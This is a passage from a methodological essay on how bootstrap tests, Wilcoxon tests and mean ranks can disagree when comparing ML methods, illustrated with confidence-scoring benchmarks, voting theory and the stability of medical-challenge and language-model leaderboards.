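How much this matters depends on how close the methods are, and on SVHN they are very close. The table lists the nine best methods there, with their AUGRC (multiplied by 1,000) on the original test set and their ranks under each metric. MSR uses the highest class probability as the confidence score, PE uses the entropy of the class probabilities, and MLS uses the network's highest raw output. MCD scores combine several passes through the network with some units randomly switched off. DG stands for DeepGamblers, a training method that lets the network abstain, and TEMP means that the outputs are rescaled. ConfidNet is an extra network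 trained to predict confidence.

| Method | AUGRC × 1,000 | Place by AUGRC | Place by AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-MCD-MSR | 3.38 | 1 | 1 |
| MCD-MSR | 3.40 | 2 | 4 |
| DG-PE | 3.41 | 3 | 2 |
| DG-TEMP-MLS | 3.41 | 3 | 3 |
| ConfidNet | 3.43 | 5 | 5 |
| MSR | 3.44 | 6 | 8 |
| PE | 3.44 | 6 | 8 |
| TEMP-MLS | 3.44 | 6 | 7 |
| MCD-PE | 3.47 | 9 | 6 |

The nine scores lie between 3.38 and 3.47, while those of the other four methods range from 3.55 to 5.56. MCD-MSR enters the top three under AUGRC by a margin of 0.01, or one undetected error per 100,000 cases, averaged over all thresholds.

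The published table gives no standard errors, so it doesn't show which of these gaps exceed the noise. By the calculation above, a gap of 0.01 passes Holm's strictest threshold with 500 bootstrap samples if its paired standard error is below about 0.06 on the same scale. An ordinary uncorrected test at the 5% level would require a standard error below 0.006. If the standard error were 0.05, the map would probably show a significant win, but a new test set of the same size would preserve the order only about 56% of the time (assuming that all true gaps were equally plausible beforehand). The map can therefore be filled even when the order of the nine methods is close to arbitrary.

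### Does the comparison of the two metrics survive?

Traub and colleagues could reply that their conclusion is about metrics, not about which confidence score is best. Computing AURC and AUGRC on the same cases is enough to show that they order the same methods differently. Their comparison on the original test sets, without resampling, also gives different rankings.

The reply is largely right, though the rankings on the original test sets show fewer changes at the top. The same three methods lead under both metrics on three of the six data sets, but not on BREEDS, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Some of the difference arises because the researchers chose certain training settings separately for each metric, so the two rankings do not always compare identical models. When they used the same settings for both, the leading three differed only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Lower ranks still changed considerably.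 For example, MCD-PE ranked fifth by AURC and ninth by AUGRC on BREEDS.

Their analysis of the metrics is stronger evidence than the rankings. For right-or-wrong scores they derive the formula

AUGRC = (1 − R) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is the classifier's accuracy and R is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. AUGRC therefore always improves if either a or R rises while the other stays the same. AURC offers no such guarantee. In an artificial example with 20 predictions, Traub and colleagues show that AURC can improve even though both the accuracy and R have become worse.

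The same thing happens with real data. On CIFAR-10, DG-Res, a confidence score that comes from the abstain option in DeepGamblers, has higher accuracy and a higher R than MCD-PE. AUGRC ranks DG-Res third and MCD-PE seventh, but AURC ranks DG-Res eighth and MCD-PE fifth. The reversal comes from a few of DG-Res's 446 errors that it made with very high confidence, on images that are ambiguous or mislabeled.

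This argument does not depend on the significance maps. The maps cannot distinguish the change on CIFAR-10, which has an identifiable cause, from the change on SVHN, where any two metrics might order nine nearly equal methods differently. A direct check would be to count the bootstrap samples in which the two metrics disagree about a particular pair of methods. If AURC ranks MCD-PE higher and AUGRC ranks DG-Res higher in nearly all the bootstrap samples, the disagreement is unlikely to be an accident of the test set. This check would be particularly useful here because so few images are involved, and many bootstrap samples leave some of them out.

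### Tests that use the bootstrap properly

The bootstrap can support a valid test of a set-level metric, provided the analyst compares the observed gap with the spread of the bootstrap gaps and does not divide that spread by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. There are several ways to do this, and they usually agree.

One option is to use the samples only to estimate the standard error. *pROC*, a software package for comparing AUCs, draws 2,000 samples by default and takes the standard deviation of the AUC differences across them. It then divides the observed difference by this standard deviation and gets the p-value from the normal distribution. More samples make this estimate more precise but do not reduce the standard error itself. With 500 samples the estimate is typically within a few per cent of its final value, so Traub and colleagues drew enough samples for this method.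 A gap would then need to reach 3.41 standard errors, instead of 0.16, to pass Holm's first threshold.

Another way is to count the bootstrap samples in which the leading method loses. Their fraction of the total is approximately a one-sided p-value. An interval for the paired difference leads to the same conclusion. If the middle 95% of the bootstrap differences excludes zero, the gap is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

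*Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test on four models that identify hospital patients who may be ready to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It draws 1,000 bootstrap samples, using the same cases for every model, and compares the best model on each metric with the other three. The best model counts as significantly better than another if it wins in more than 99.2% of the samples. This threshold is 1 − α/2, where α is 0.05 divided by the three comparisons (a Bonferroni correction). With the same correction, a two-sided Wilcoxon test on the same 1,000 samples would have found a significant difference if the best model won in about 53% of them.

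Some comparisons remained inconclusive under the stricter rule. On data from a London hospital group, one version of their own model had the best score on all four metrics. Its lead over gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method, was significant for AUC (0.867 against 0.862). A similar lead in average precision (0.800 against 0.794), which gives more weight to the top of the list, was not significant.

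The test is probably still somewhat too lenient, because the bootstrap appears to resample individual predictions, many of which concern the same patient. The 22,615 predictions in the American test set come from 6,333 admissions. Resampling patients instead of predictions would be safer.

Counting requires many samples when the threshold is very strict. For 156 tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.00032, but the smallest nonzero fraction that 500 samples can give is 0.002. Getting an expected 32 losses at the threshold would take about 100,000 samples, or 600 hours on one processor core at three hours per 500 samples. Urbano and colleagues used a million resamples in their simulations because they wanted to study small significance levels. In a test of this kind, the number of resamples affects only the precision of the p-value. The standard-error method avoids the need for so many samples,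 provided that the differences are close to normal.

A third way addresses the fault that Janitza and colleagues describe by shifting the bootstrap differences so that their mean is zero, as the null hypothesis requires, and counting how often a shifted difference is at least as large as the observed one. The psychology paper *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) applies a version of this rule by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues to methods of choosing questionnaire items. If the observed difference is δ, the p-value is the fraction of samples in which the difference exceeds 2δ. The threshold is 2δ because the bootstrap differences centre on δ, so shifting their mean to zero turns a difference of 2δ into δ. When the bootstrap differences are symmetric, this fraction equals the fraction of samples below zero, so shifting and simple counting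 give the same p-value.

*MicroRNA target gene prediction model based on input-feature dependency* compares a new model with five others on AUC and F1, using 10,000 paired resamples and a Bonferroni correction. The procedure is sound, but the paper makes a small error in calling the test two-sided. Its p-value is the fraction of resamples in which the new model fails to score higher, which is a one-sided p-value. A two-sided test would need to double it.

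The closest parallel to the benchmark of Traub and colleagues is *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026), which studies how well confidence scores keep up with a language model as it learns. Wang and colleagues measure the scores by AUC and other set-level metrics at several stages of training, and average over random seeds. They draw 10,000 bootstrap samples and call a method significantly worse than the best one if a one-sided 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Every stage is tested on the same questions, so they draw the questions once for each bootstrap sample and use them for all stages. They note that treating answers from different stages as independent would exaggerate the significance.

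They mention no correction for multiple comparisons when describing the test. That is a weakness in tables with many methods and metrics, but it is easy to fix by applying Holm's procedure to the p-values from any of these bootstrap tests.

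## Why can a method rank below a neighbour it significantly beats?

In their benchmark of confidence scores, Traub and colleagues found a few cases where a method had a worse mean rank over the bootstrap samples than a neighbour it significantly beat in a Wilcoxon test on the same samples. They explain that this can happen when the lower-ranked method's ranks vary more from sample to sample. They do not think it affects their conclusions about the two metrics, but they advise against choosing a single best method from the ranking alone.

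Tests on bootstrap samples reach significance far too easily, as the previous section explained, which makes such conflicts more common. But a conflict can also arise when the test is valid and the cases are independent. The artificial examples below show how.

### When the ranking uses mean scores

Suppose two methods, A and B, outline a tumour on ten scans. A's Dice score is higher than B's on nine of them, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 points. On the tenth scan, A misses most of the tumour and scores 50 points lower than B.

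The loss is the largest difference, so it gets rank 10, and the wins get ranks 1 to 9. The rank sums are 45 for A and 10 for B. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs, 43 give a negative rank sum of 10 or less, so the one-sided p-value for A being better is 43/1,024, or 0.042. But A's wins add up to 45 points and its loss is 50, so B's mean score is half a point higher, and a ranking by mean score puts A below B even though A significantly beats it.

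More data in the same pattern would not remove the conflict. With 100 scans, the Wilcoxon statistic would be 5.4 standard deviations in A's favour, but B's mean would still be half a point higher. The test gives a 50-point loss the same weight as a 10-point loss, whereas the mean includes all 50 points.

The data support the claim that A usually does better, but they don't establish which method has the higher true mean. B's lead of half a point is much smaller than the standard error of the mean difference, which is about 5.6 points with ten scans and 1.7 with 100. A ranking by mean score puts B first however small its lead.

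### When the ranking uses mean ranks

Suppose that five methods are compared on 100 independent cases. On 70 of them, A comes first and B second, 0.010 behind. On the other 30, B comes first and A last, but A is only 0.008 behind B.

A's mean rank is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, and B's is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so B ranks first and A second. But the Wilcoxon test strongly favours A, because each of A's 30 losses is smaller than any of its 70 wins. The rank sums are 4,585 for A and 465 for B, more than seven standard deviations from their expected value under the null hypothesis. A also has the higher mean score, by 0.0046.

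If we remove the other three methods, A's mean rank becomes 1.3 and B's stays at 1.7, so A now leads although no score has changed. The three methods never beat B, but they all beat A on 30 cases. A ranks fifth on those cases when the three are included and second when they are removed.

The Nemenyi and Wilcoxon tests, both standard, can give significant results in opposite directions. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the critical difference between mean ranks for five methods is 0.43. The gap of 0.5 exceeds this, so B would be significantly better than A under the Nemenyi test, while A would be significantly better than B under the Wilcoxon test.

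### How each rule weighs a win

The conflict is easier to understand if we write all the rules in the same form. For each case, let d be A's score minus B's. Every rule gives the case a weight w and then adds up

sign(d) × w

over all the cases. A is ahead if the total is positive. The rules differ only in the weight:

- Counting wins, as the sign test does, gives every case a weight of 1.
- The mean score uses the size of the difference.
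- The Wilcoxon test uses the rank of that size among all the differences between A and B.
- The mean rank uses the number of places between A and B on that case, which is one plus the number of methods that score between them (if there are no ties).

The table applies these weights to the example with 100 cases.

| Rule | Weight of each win for A | Weight of each win for B | Total for A (70 wins) | Total for B (30 wins) |
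|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | 1 | 1 | 70 | 30 |
| Mean score | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Wilcoxon test | 65.5 | 15.5 | 4,585 | 465 |
| Mean rank | 1 | 4 | 70 | 120 |

Two rules can order A and B differently only if one rule gives A's wins a larger share of the total weight than the other does. One way this happens is that one method wins often by a little and the other wins rarely by a lot. The other way is that many methods score between A and B when one of them wins, but few do when the other wins. This is possible even for neighbours in the final ranking, because they can still be far apart on individual cases.

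Even with no other methods in the comparison, a method can rank below one it significantly beats if its wins are larger but less frequent than its losses. In an earlier example with 600 scans, A beat B by 0.20 on 200 scans and lost by 0.10 on 400, and the Wilcoxon test favoured A with p = 0.007. If A and B were the only methods, B would still have the better mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67.

If tied methods share the average rank, a method cannot rank below a neighbour it significantly beats when each case is scored only as right or wrong. The average rank and the Wilcoxon test then both give equal weight to every case on which the two methods differ. The conflict can arise only with graded per-case scores, such as Dice coefficients, or when methods are compared on units such as data sets or bootstrap samples.

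### Does greater variability explain the conflict?

Traub and colleagues attribute the conflict to the lower-ranked method's ranks varying more. They describe the Wilcoxon test as a comparison of ranks in the text, but refer to metric values in the caption of their significance maps. The conflict can arise with either comparison, but for somewhat different reasons.

Suppose first that the Wilcoxon test is applied to the methods' ranks. Among six methods, A comes first and B second in 80 out of 100 samples, and in the other 20 B comes first and A sixth. When the test ranks the differences by size, the 80 one-place differences each get a rank of 40.5 and the 20 five-place differences each get 90.5, so the rank sums are 3,240 for A and 1,810 for B. The test favours A by 2.6 standard deviations (one-sided p = 0.004), and with 500 samples in the same proportions the margin would be 5.8. But A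 gains 80 places on B in total when it wins and loses 100 when it doesn't, so its mean rank is 2.0, worse than B's 1.8.

This fits the explanation, since A's ranks have a standard deviation of 2.0 and B's only 0.4. But if we reverse every ranking, so that first place becomes sixth and second becomes fifth, B beats A by one place in 80 samples and loses by five in 20, and the test favours B. B's mean rank is then 5.2 and A's is 5.0, so B ranks below a neighbour it significantly beats. The standard deviations don't change, so the lower-ranked method, B, is now the steadier one.

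The conflict in the example comes from asymmetric differences between the two methods' ranks, not from greater variability. When such differences are symmetric about their mean, their pseudomedian equals that mean, and the Wilcoxon test favours the method with the better mean rank, however much either method's rank varies. Occasional collapses make a method's ranks both more variable and more asymmetric, which is probably why variability looks like the cause.

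Crowding matters more if the test uses the metric values. The differences between two methods' values over bootstrap samples are usually close to normal, and so symmetric, but the differences in rank may not be. Suppose that higher scores are better, and that B's score hardly changes from sample to sample while A's varies. In units of A's standard deviation, A's mean score is 0.2 above B's, and five other steady methods lie close together, 0.5 below B. A beats B in 58% of samples, and a Wilcoxon test on the values from 500 samples would typically favour A by about four standard deviations. But A comes seventh in 24% of samples, so its mean rank is 2.6, against 1.6 for B.

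If the five other methods instead score 0.5 above B, and A averages 0.2 below B, then B is significantly better than A but has the worse mean rank, 6.4 against 5.4, because A sometimes scores above all five. A's rank can jump because its scores vary, but which of the two gets the better mean rank depends on where the other five methods score.

The benchmark had such a crowd on the pictures of house numbers, where four of the 13 methods had AUGRC scores of 3.43 or 3.44 (multiplied by 1,000), so a small change could move another method past all four. The explanation by Traub and colleagues is therefore incomplete, because variability can contribute to a conflict only alongside lopsided differences or uneven crowding.

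### The mean rank as an election

Voting theorists have studied this conflict since the 18th century. If we treat each case as a voter who ranks the k methods, we can score the methods with the Borda count, which gives k − 1 points to a voter's first choice, k − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. A method's mean rank is k minus its average number of points, so mean rank and the Borda count always give the same order.

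The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, proposed instead to elect the candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way vote. This candidate is now called the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives Condorcet's example with 81 voters, in which the two approaches elect different candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
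| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B gets 109 Borda points to A's 101, which gives B the better mean rank, 1.65 against 1.75. Changing the points for each place could make A win only if second place earned more than first.

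The five-method example with 100 cases is more extreme, because A comes first on 70 of them and still loses to B, by 280 points to 330. Felsenthal (2010) calls this the absolute majority paradox, in which a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters is not elected. Peter Fishburn proved that, for any number of candidates from three upwards, there are elections in which all but one of the rivals score higher than the Condorcet winner, whatever points each place earns. Among 13 methods, one that beats each of the others on most cases could therefore finish 12th.

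Whether this is a fault of the Borda count is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Donald Saari's objection the most persuasive argument against always electing the Condorcet winner. In the example with 81 voters, we can set aside ten voters with each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. These 30 voters seem to cancel out, because each candidate comes first, second and third equally often among them. The same is true of one voter with each of the orders ACB, CBA and BAC. The remaining 48 voters all put C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20, so A's majority comes entirely from the voters who supposedly cancel out.

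The argument is reasonable for a group that must find the best overall compromise among three candidates, but less convincing for someone who has to choose between methods A and B. A does better than B on 20 of the first 30 cases, and it is hard to see why C's position should cancel that evidence.

Public arenas for language models can also produce the same ranking as a Borda count. Users choose between two models' answers, and the arenas commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to these choices. The fitted model assigns each language model a strength that determines its chances of winning. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) includes a proof that this gives the same order as the Borda count if every pair of language models meets equally often. A language model can therefore win most of its direct contests with a rival and still rank below that rival.

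### Tests that depend on the other methods

A test based on mean ranks, such as the Nemenyi test, shares this dependence on the rest of the field. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, by Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, uses three examples to argue against such tests. (The paper gives better methods higher ranks. The figures here use rank 1 as the best.)

In the first example, the other methods in the comparison create the difference between A and B. A has an accuracy of 50% on ten data sets and 80% on another ten, while B has 80% on the first ten and 50% on the others. When only these two are compared, the t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test all give p = 1. Three more algorithms are then added. All three fall between A and B on the data sets where B wins, but none does where A wins. The mean ranks become 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical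 difference of about 1.4, so B is significantly better by the mean-ranks test.

In the second example, the presence of other methods makes the mean-ranks test miss a real difference. B's scores on 20 data sets are on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than A's, but three other algorithms are far better than both. A sign test on A and B detects the difference 94% of the time, and the mean-ranks test only 4.6% of the time. A and B nearly always take the last two places, so the gap between their mean ranks can hardly exceed 1. The formula for the critical difference assumes that all orders of the five algorithms are equally likely, which makes the variance of the gap five times as large as it would be with A and B alone. The critical difference is 0.98, so B has to beat A on practically every data set.

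This assumption is especially odd because researchers run the pairwise tests only after the Friedman test has rejected it. According to the paper, the mean-ranks test may also fail to control false positives. If one algorithm differs from the others, which are all equal, the chance of finding a false difference among the equal ones can exceed the intended 5%.

The third example uses the seven real classifiers mentioned earlier. It compares naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with hidden naive Bayes, a refinement of it. When the other two classifiers are the decision tree J48 and AODE, the mean ranks are 3.08 for naive Bayes and 2.32 for hidden naive Bayes. The gap is 3.06 standard errors, which is significant because it exceeds the corrected threshold of 2.64. If a variant of J48 replaces AODE, the mean ranks become 2.90 and 2.29, and the gap falls to 2.46 standard errors, which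 is no longer significant.

This pair can be grouped with two of the other five classifiers in ten ways, and the difference is significant in seven of them. The outcome for three other pairs also depended on which other classifiers were in the group. A Wilcoxon test on naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes gives p = 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are present, which is significant after correction in any group of four.

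### Choosing the competition

Researchers can exploit this dependence, even by accident. A reviewer of the mean-ranks paper pointed out that a team can improve a new algorithm's standing against an existing rival by also entering several weaker versions of it. When the rival wins, it finishes just one place ahead of the new algorithm, but when it loses, it may finish behind the weaker versions too. If there are three weaker versions and they all beat the rival whenever the new algorithm does, each win counts for four places and each loss for one, so the new algorithm needs to win on only slightly more than 20% of the data sets to get the better mean rank.

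*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the effect with published results on 108 data sets for algorithms that classify time series, such as sensor readings. It compares InceptionTime, a deep learning method, with DrCIF, which uses features from intervals of the series. When the comparison also includes ResNet, a weaker deep learning method, InceptionTime has the better mean rank. Replacing ResNet with STSF, a weaker interval method, moves DrCIF ahead.

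The swap also makes the difference between the two methods significant, even though the pair's Wilcoxon p-value stays the same. The significance threshold changes because, under Holm's correction, it depends on the total number of pairs and on how many have smaller p-values. Replacing one entrant with another that the rest beat more clearly keeps the total the same but can increase the number of pairs with smaller p-values, which loosens the threshold. Adding an entrant can't loosen it, because every new pair also increases the total. Pairwise tests therefore remove most of the dependence on other methods, but the usual corrections reintroduce some of it.

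In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals when they ranked language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. On a set of history questions, Claude-3-Opus came third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus down to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Such reversals were possible in 44 of 57 subjects. With only three criteria, though, moving one place on one of them changes the average rank by a third of a place, so rankings averaged over hundreds of cases should be much less fragile.

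The mean-ranks paper recommends replacing the mean-ranks test with sign tests or Wilcoxon tests, corrected for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test has more power than the sign test, but it also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. The paper states a preference for Bayesian versions of either test. This advice is sound for deciding whether A and B differ, but it doesn't address the order in which a diagram lists the methods.

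Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues note that many researchers have adopted the Wilcoxon test but still list methods by mean rank. A method can then rank below a neighbour it significantly beats, because the Wilcoxon test is not based on those mean ranks. A test on mean ranks has many faults, but it can never find a method significantly better than one with a better mean rank.

### The case for mean ranks

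The best argument for mean ranks is that they always produce an order, possibly with ties. Pairwise results may form a cycle, as with the three dice described earlier, but Brunner and colleagues show that the dice have equal mean ranks if each is rolled equally often, and a tie seems a fair summary. *Beyond Arrow* found cycles of majority preferences in 51 of the 57 subjects when it treated three measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters.

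Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with at least three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one voter a dictator, and compare two candidates without regard to the others. The mean rank fails the last condition, while majority voting on pairs can produce an inconsistent order. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, which uses the sizes of the differences, but averaging scores makes sense only if they are comparable across cases or data sets.

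Circles may also be less common at the top of a ranking when whole tasks act as the voters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections, one with 22 language models on 57 subjects and the other with 4,507 models on 24 tasks. Both had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat every other on a majority of tasks.

Their main finding supports mean ranks for a different reason, which is that mean ranks are harder to manipulate by training on the benchmark's tasks. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to first place, assuming that training on a task leads to a perfect score. They used the mean win rate, the average share of models that a model matches or beats, which gives the same order as the mean rank when there are no ties. In the collection of 57 subjects, a typical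 model needed 44.5 under the mean win rate, 29 under pairwise majority and 16 under the mean score. With 24 tasks, the figures were 22, 12 and 13.

Under mean ranks, it is hard to win by training on the test data, but easier to cheat by entering weak copies of one's own method. Organisers can limit this by fixing the list of entrants or allowing one entry per team. HELM, a project that evaluates language models, originally chose the mean win rate because its tests used metrics on different scales. In 2025, it used mean scores for a new leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

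### Which result to use

For choosing between two methods, the mean rank over a larger field is the least useful of these measures, since it includes places gained or lost against methods that nobody is considering. The differences between the two methods' scores are better evidence. In the example with 100 cases, A wins more often and by slightly larger margins, and nothing in the scores favours B. Where A ranks fifth, it is only 0.008 behind first place.

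If the total or average result matters, as when the harm from each error adds up, methods should be ranked by mean score, and the test should also compare means, using either a paired t-test or a bootstrap of the mean difference. The test can then show that the leader's advantage is uncertain, but never that the leader is significantly worse. In the example with ten scans, it would correctly leave the order of A and B undecided.

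The share of wins and the Wilcoxon test are more relevant for judging which method does better on a typical case, but anyone acting on the result should first look at the losses. A method that wins on 90% of patients by a trivial amount and fails completely on the rest is a poor choice for a hospital. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues similarly note that mean ranks strongly favour a method with many tiny wins over one with a few large ones.

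The mean rank over bootstrap samples is appropriate for predicting where a method would place if the organisers repeated the competition with the same entrants and a new test set. However, it still depends on which cases happened to be in the original test set, and it is little help in predicting how the method would do against different entrants. For set-level metrics like those of Traub and colleagues, it is simpler to order the methods by their scores on the full test set and compare each gap with its paired standard error. A method that significantly beats another then always ranks above it, and readers can see which gaps are too small to distinguish from noise.

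## How much have published rankings moved?

Researchers measure how far a published ranking can move by changing one part of the benchmark and ranking the methods again. Most studies change only the test cases, because bootstrapping a table of scores takes almost no computation. Others have changed the ranking rule, the people who labelled the images, the metric, the prompts or how the models were trained. Each of these changes can put a different method first.

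### Redrawing the cases of medical competitions

For their survey of biomedical competitions, Maier-Hein and colleagues requested every algorithm's score on every test case from the organisers of all 14 medical image segmentation competitions held in 2015. Thirteen supplied the scores, which covered 124 tasks. The researchers excluded tasks with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, as well as one task that was unsuitable for a chosen metric. For each of the remaining 56 tasks, they ranked the algorithms by mean score and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples.

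They did this for three metrics: the Dice coefficient, the Hausdorff distance (the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other) and HD95, which replaces that largest distance with the 95th percentile. The original winner stayed first throughout the bootstrap in 12 tasks (21%) by Dice, 6 (11%) by the Hausdorff distance and 5 (9%) by HD95.

Staying first in all 1,000 samples is a strict standard. To have an even chance of meeting it against a single rival, a winner needs a lead of about 3.2 standard errors, almost twice what a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. Some of the winners that failed may therefore have been clearly better than their closest rival. The rankings look less unstable when we count the serious rivals. In the median task, 15% of the losing teams came first by Dice in at least 1% of the samples. The tasks had about 7.5 losing teams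 on average, so this is roughly one team. In one task, every losing team came first that often.

Leaving out a single case could also change the winner. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams each took first place when the researchers left out a particular case. This can easily happen when a task has few cases, and the median task in the whole survey had only 20. An average lead of half a Dice point over 20 cases is a total of 10 points, so the leader falls behind if organisers remove one case that it won by more than 10.

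The stability of rankings can vary a good deal within one competition. Wiesenfarth and colleagues took nine tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 competition, and ranked its 19 algorithms by their number of significant wins. On a task with many test cases, the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, although the runner-up occasionally tied with it. On the ten-case task mentioned earlier, one algorithm's 95% interval ran from 4th place to 13th. In at least 13 of the bootstrap samples for that task, all 19 algorithms tied for first because none was significantly better than another. Rankings were very stable on three of the nine tasks, slightly less stable on another three and clearly less stable on the rest.

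### A leaderboard with 173 entries

Language model leaderboards usually have more test cases than these competitions, but also many more entrants. Xu and colleagues audited 14 such benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. An entry either solves a problem or doesn't. On 27 February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, each consisting of a language model and the software that lets it work on code.

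Two entries shared first place with 396 solved tasks, or 79.2%. The third solved 394 and the fourth 387. In bootstrap samples of 268 tasks, the two leaders came first with probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third entry with 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals from 1st to 6th place. The intervals widened quickly further down the ranking, and two entries tied for ninth place had intervals from 5th to 21st.

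Thirteen entries shared the top tier. This group grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and to 29 with 99% intervals. The next section explains how Xu and colleagues form tiers.

The table gives results for some of the other benchmarks in the audit. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench grade answers to users' requests, and LiveBench includes an instruction-following test. The overstatement is an estimate of how much luck has raised the top score.

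| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Overstatement (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
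| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.9 | 19 |

In 12 of the 14 benchmarks, several entries shared the top tier. The smallest test sets tend to produce the least settled rankings, but size is not the only factor. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom both have 114 tasks and seven entries, yet Retail has five entries in its top tier and Telecom has only one. Scores near 100% vary less by chance, which probably helps settle a ranking. WildBench grades answers from 1 to 10, and such scores usually vary less from task to task than pass-or-fail results.

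### How much the winner's score overstates its ability

The highest score on a benchmark probably reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose several models have the same true score and each pair has different results on 10% of 500 tasks. By the author's calculation, the highest observed score exceeds the true one by an average of 0.6 points with two models and 1.5 points with ten. Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory.

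They estimate its size from the same bootstrap samples. In each sample, they find the winner and subtract its score on the full test from its score in the sample. They then average these differences. Smaller samples have more noise, so they multiply the average by √(m/n), where m is the number of tasks in a sample and n the number in the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, this gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place. The two leaders tie, so each gets the average of the first- and second-place corrections, 0.90 points. Their corrected scores are both 78.3%.

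To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score dropped by 1.96 points on average, compared with a predicted 1.79. The predictions were less accurate on the smallest benchmarks. The drop was 7.8 points against a predicted 4.6 on LiveBench's instruction test, and 4.4 points against a predicted 5.9 on Tau2 Airline. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

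The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of these increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should exceed the old one by more than the overstatement. That is a rough guide at best, because luck had also raised the old leader's score. The paired standard error of the gap is a better guide. If the old and new leaders disagreed on 10% of the tasks, that error would be 1.4 points, and at least half of the 13 records would have been less than 0.6 standard errors above the previous one.

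### Rankings that held

Some published rankings have proved very stable. The *LNQ 2023 challenge* ranked six teams on 100 scans by averaging each team's ranks over the scans and two metrics, the Dice coefficient and the average distance between outlines. The winning team came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The median tau between the official and bootstrap rankings was 1, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.87 and 1. With six teams, swapping two neighbours gives a tau of 0.87, so at least three quarters of the samples changed the order of at most one pair. The teams in fourth and fifth place were the most likely to swap, since both had a mean rank of 3.9.

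The winner's median Dice coefficient was only 1.2 points above the runner-up's, and the two teams' Dice scores were about equal on most scans. The winner had a larger lead on distance, with a median error of 2.95 mm against 4.15 mm, so the ranking was probably more stable than it would have been with Dice alone.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, report a similarly stable ranking of eight language models. In each tournament, two models write competing programs to play a game such as poker or a tank battle, and revise them over 15 rounds. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each of six games, or 1,680 in total. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings gives their predicted chances of beating each other. In bootstrap experiments, more than 98% of pairs kept their order.

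That figure is weak evidence that first place is stable. Eight models make 28 pairs. If the order of the top two were random with equal odds and the other 27 pairs never changed, the average agreement would still be 27.5/28, or 98.2%. The top three models had overall ratings of 1389, 1360 and 1343, while the fourth had 1223, so most of the reversals probably occurred among the top three.

The leader also depends on the choice of games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but led in only three of the six games and was fourth in poker. It was rated 442 points above GPT-5, the runner-up, in one game and 351 points below it in another. Its average lead over GPT-5 is 32 points, with a standard error of about 110 if we treat the six games as a sample of possible games (the author's calculation). Another 1,680 tournaments in the same games would probably produce nearly the same ranking, but six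 new games might easily produce a different winner.

### Which figures are comparable

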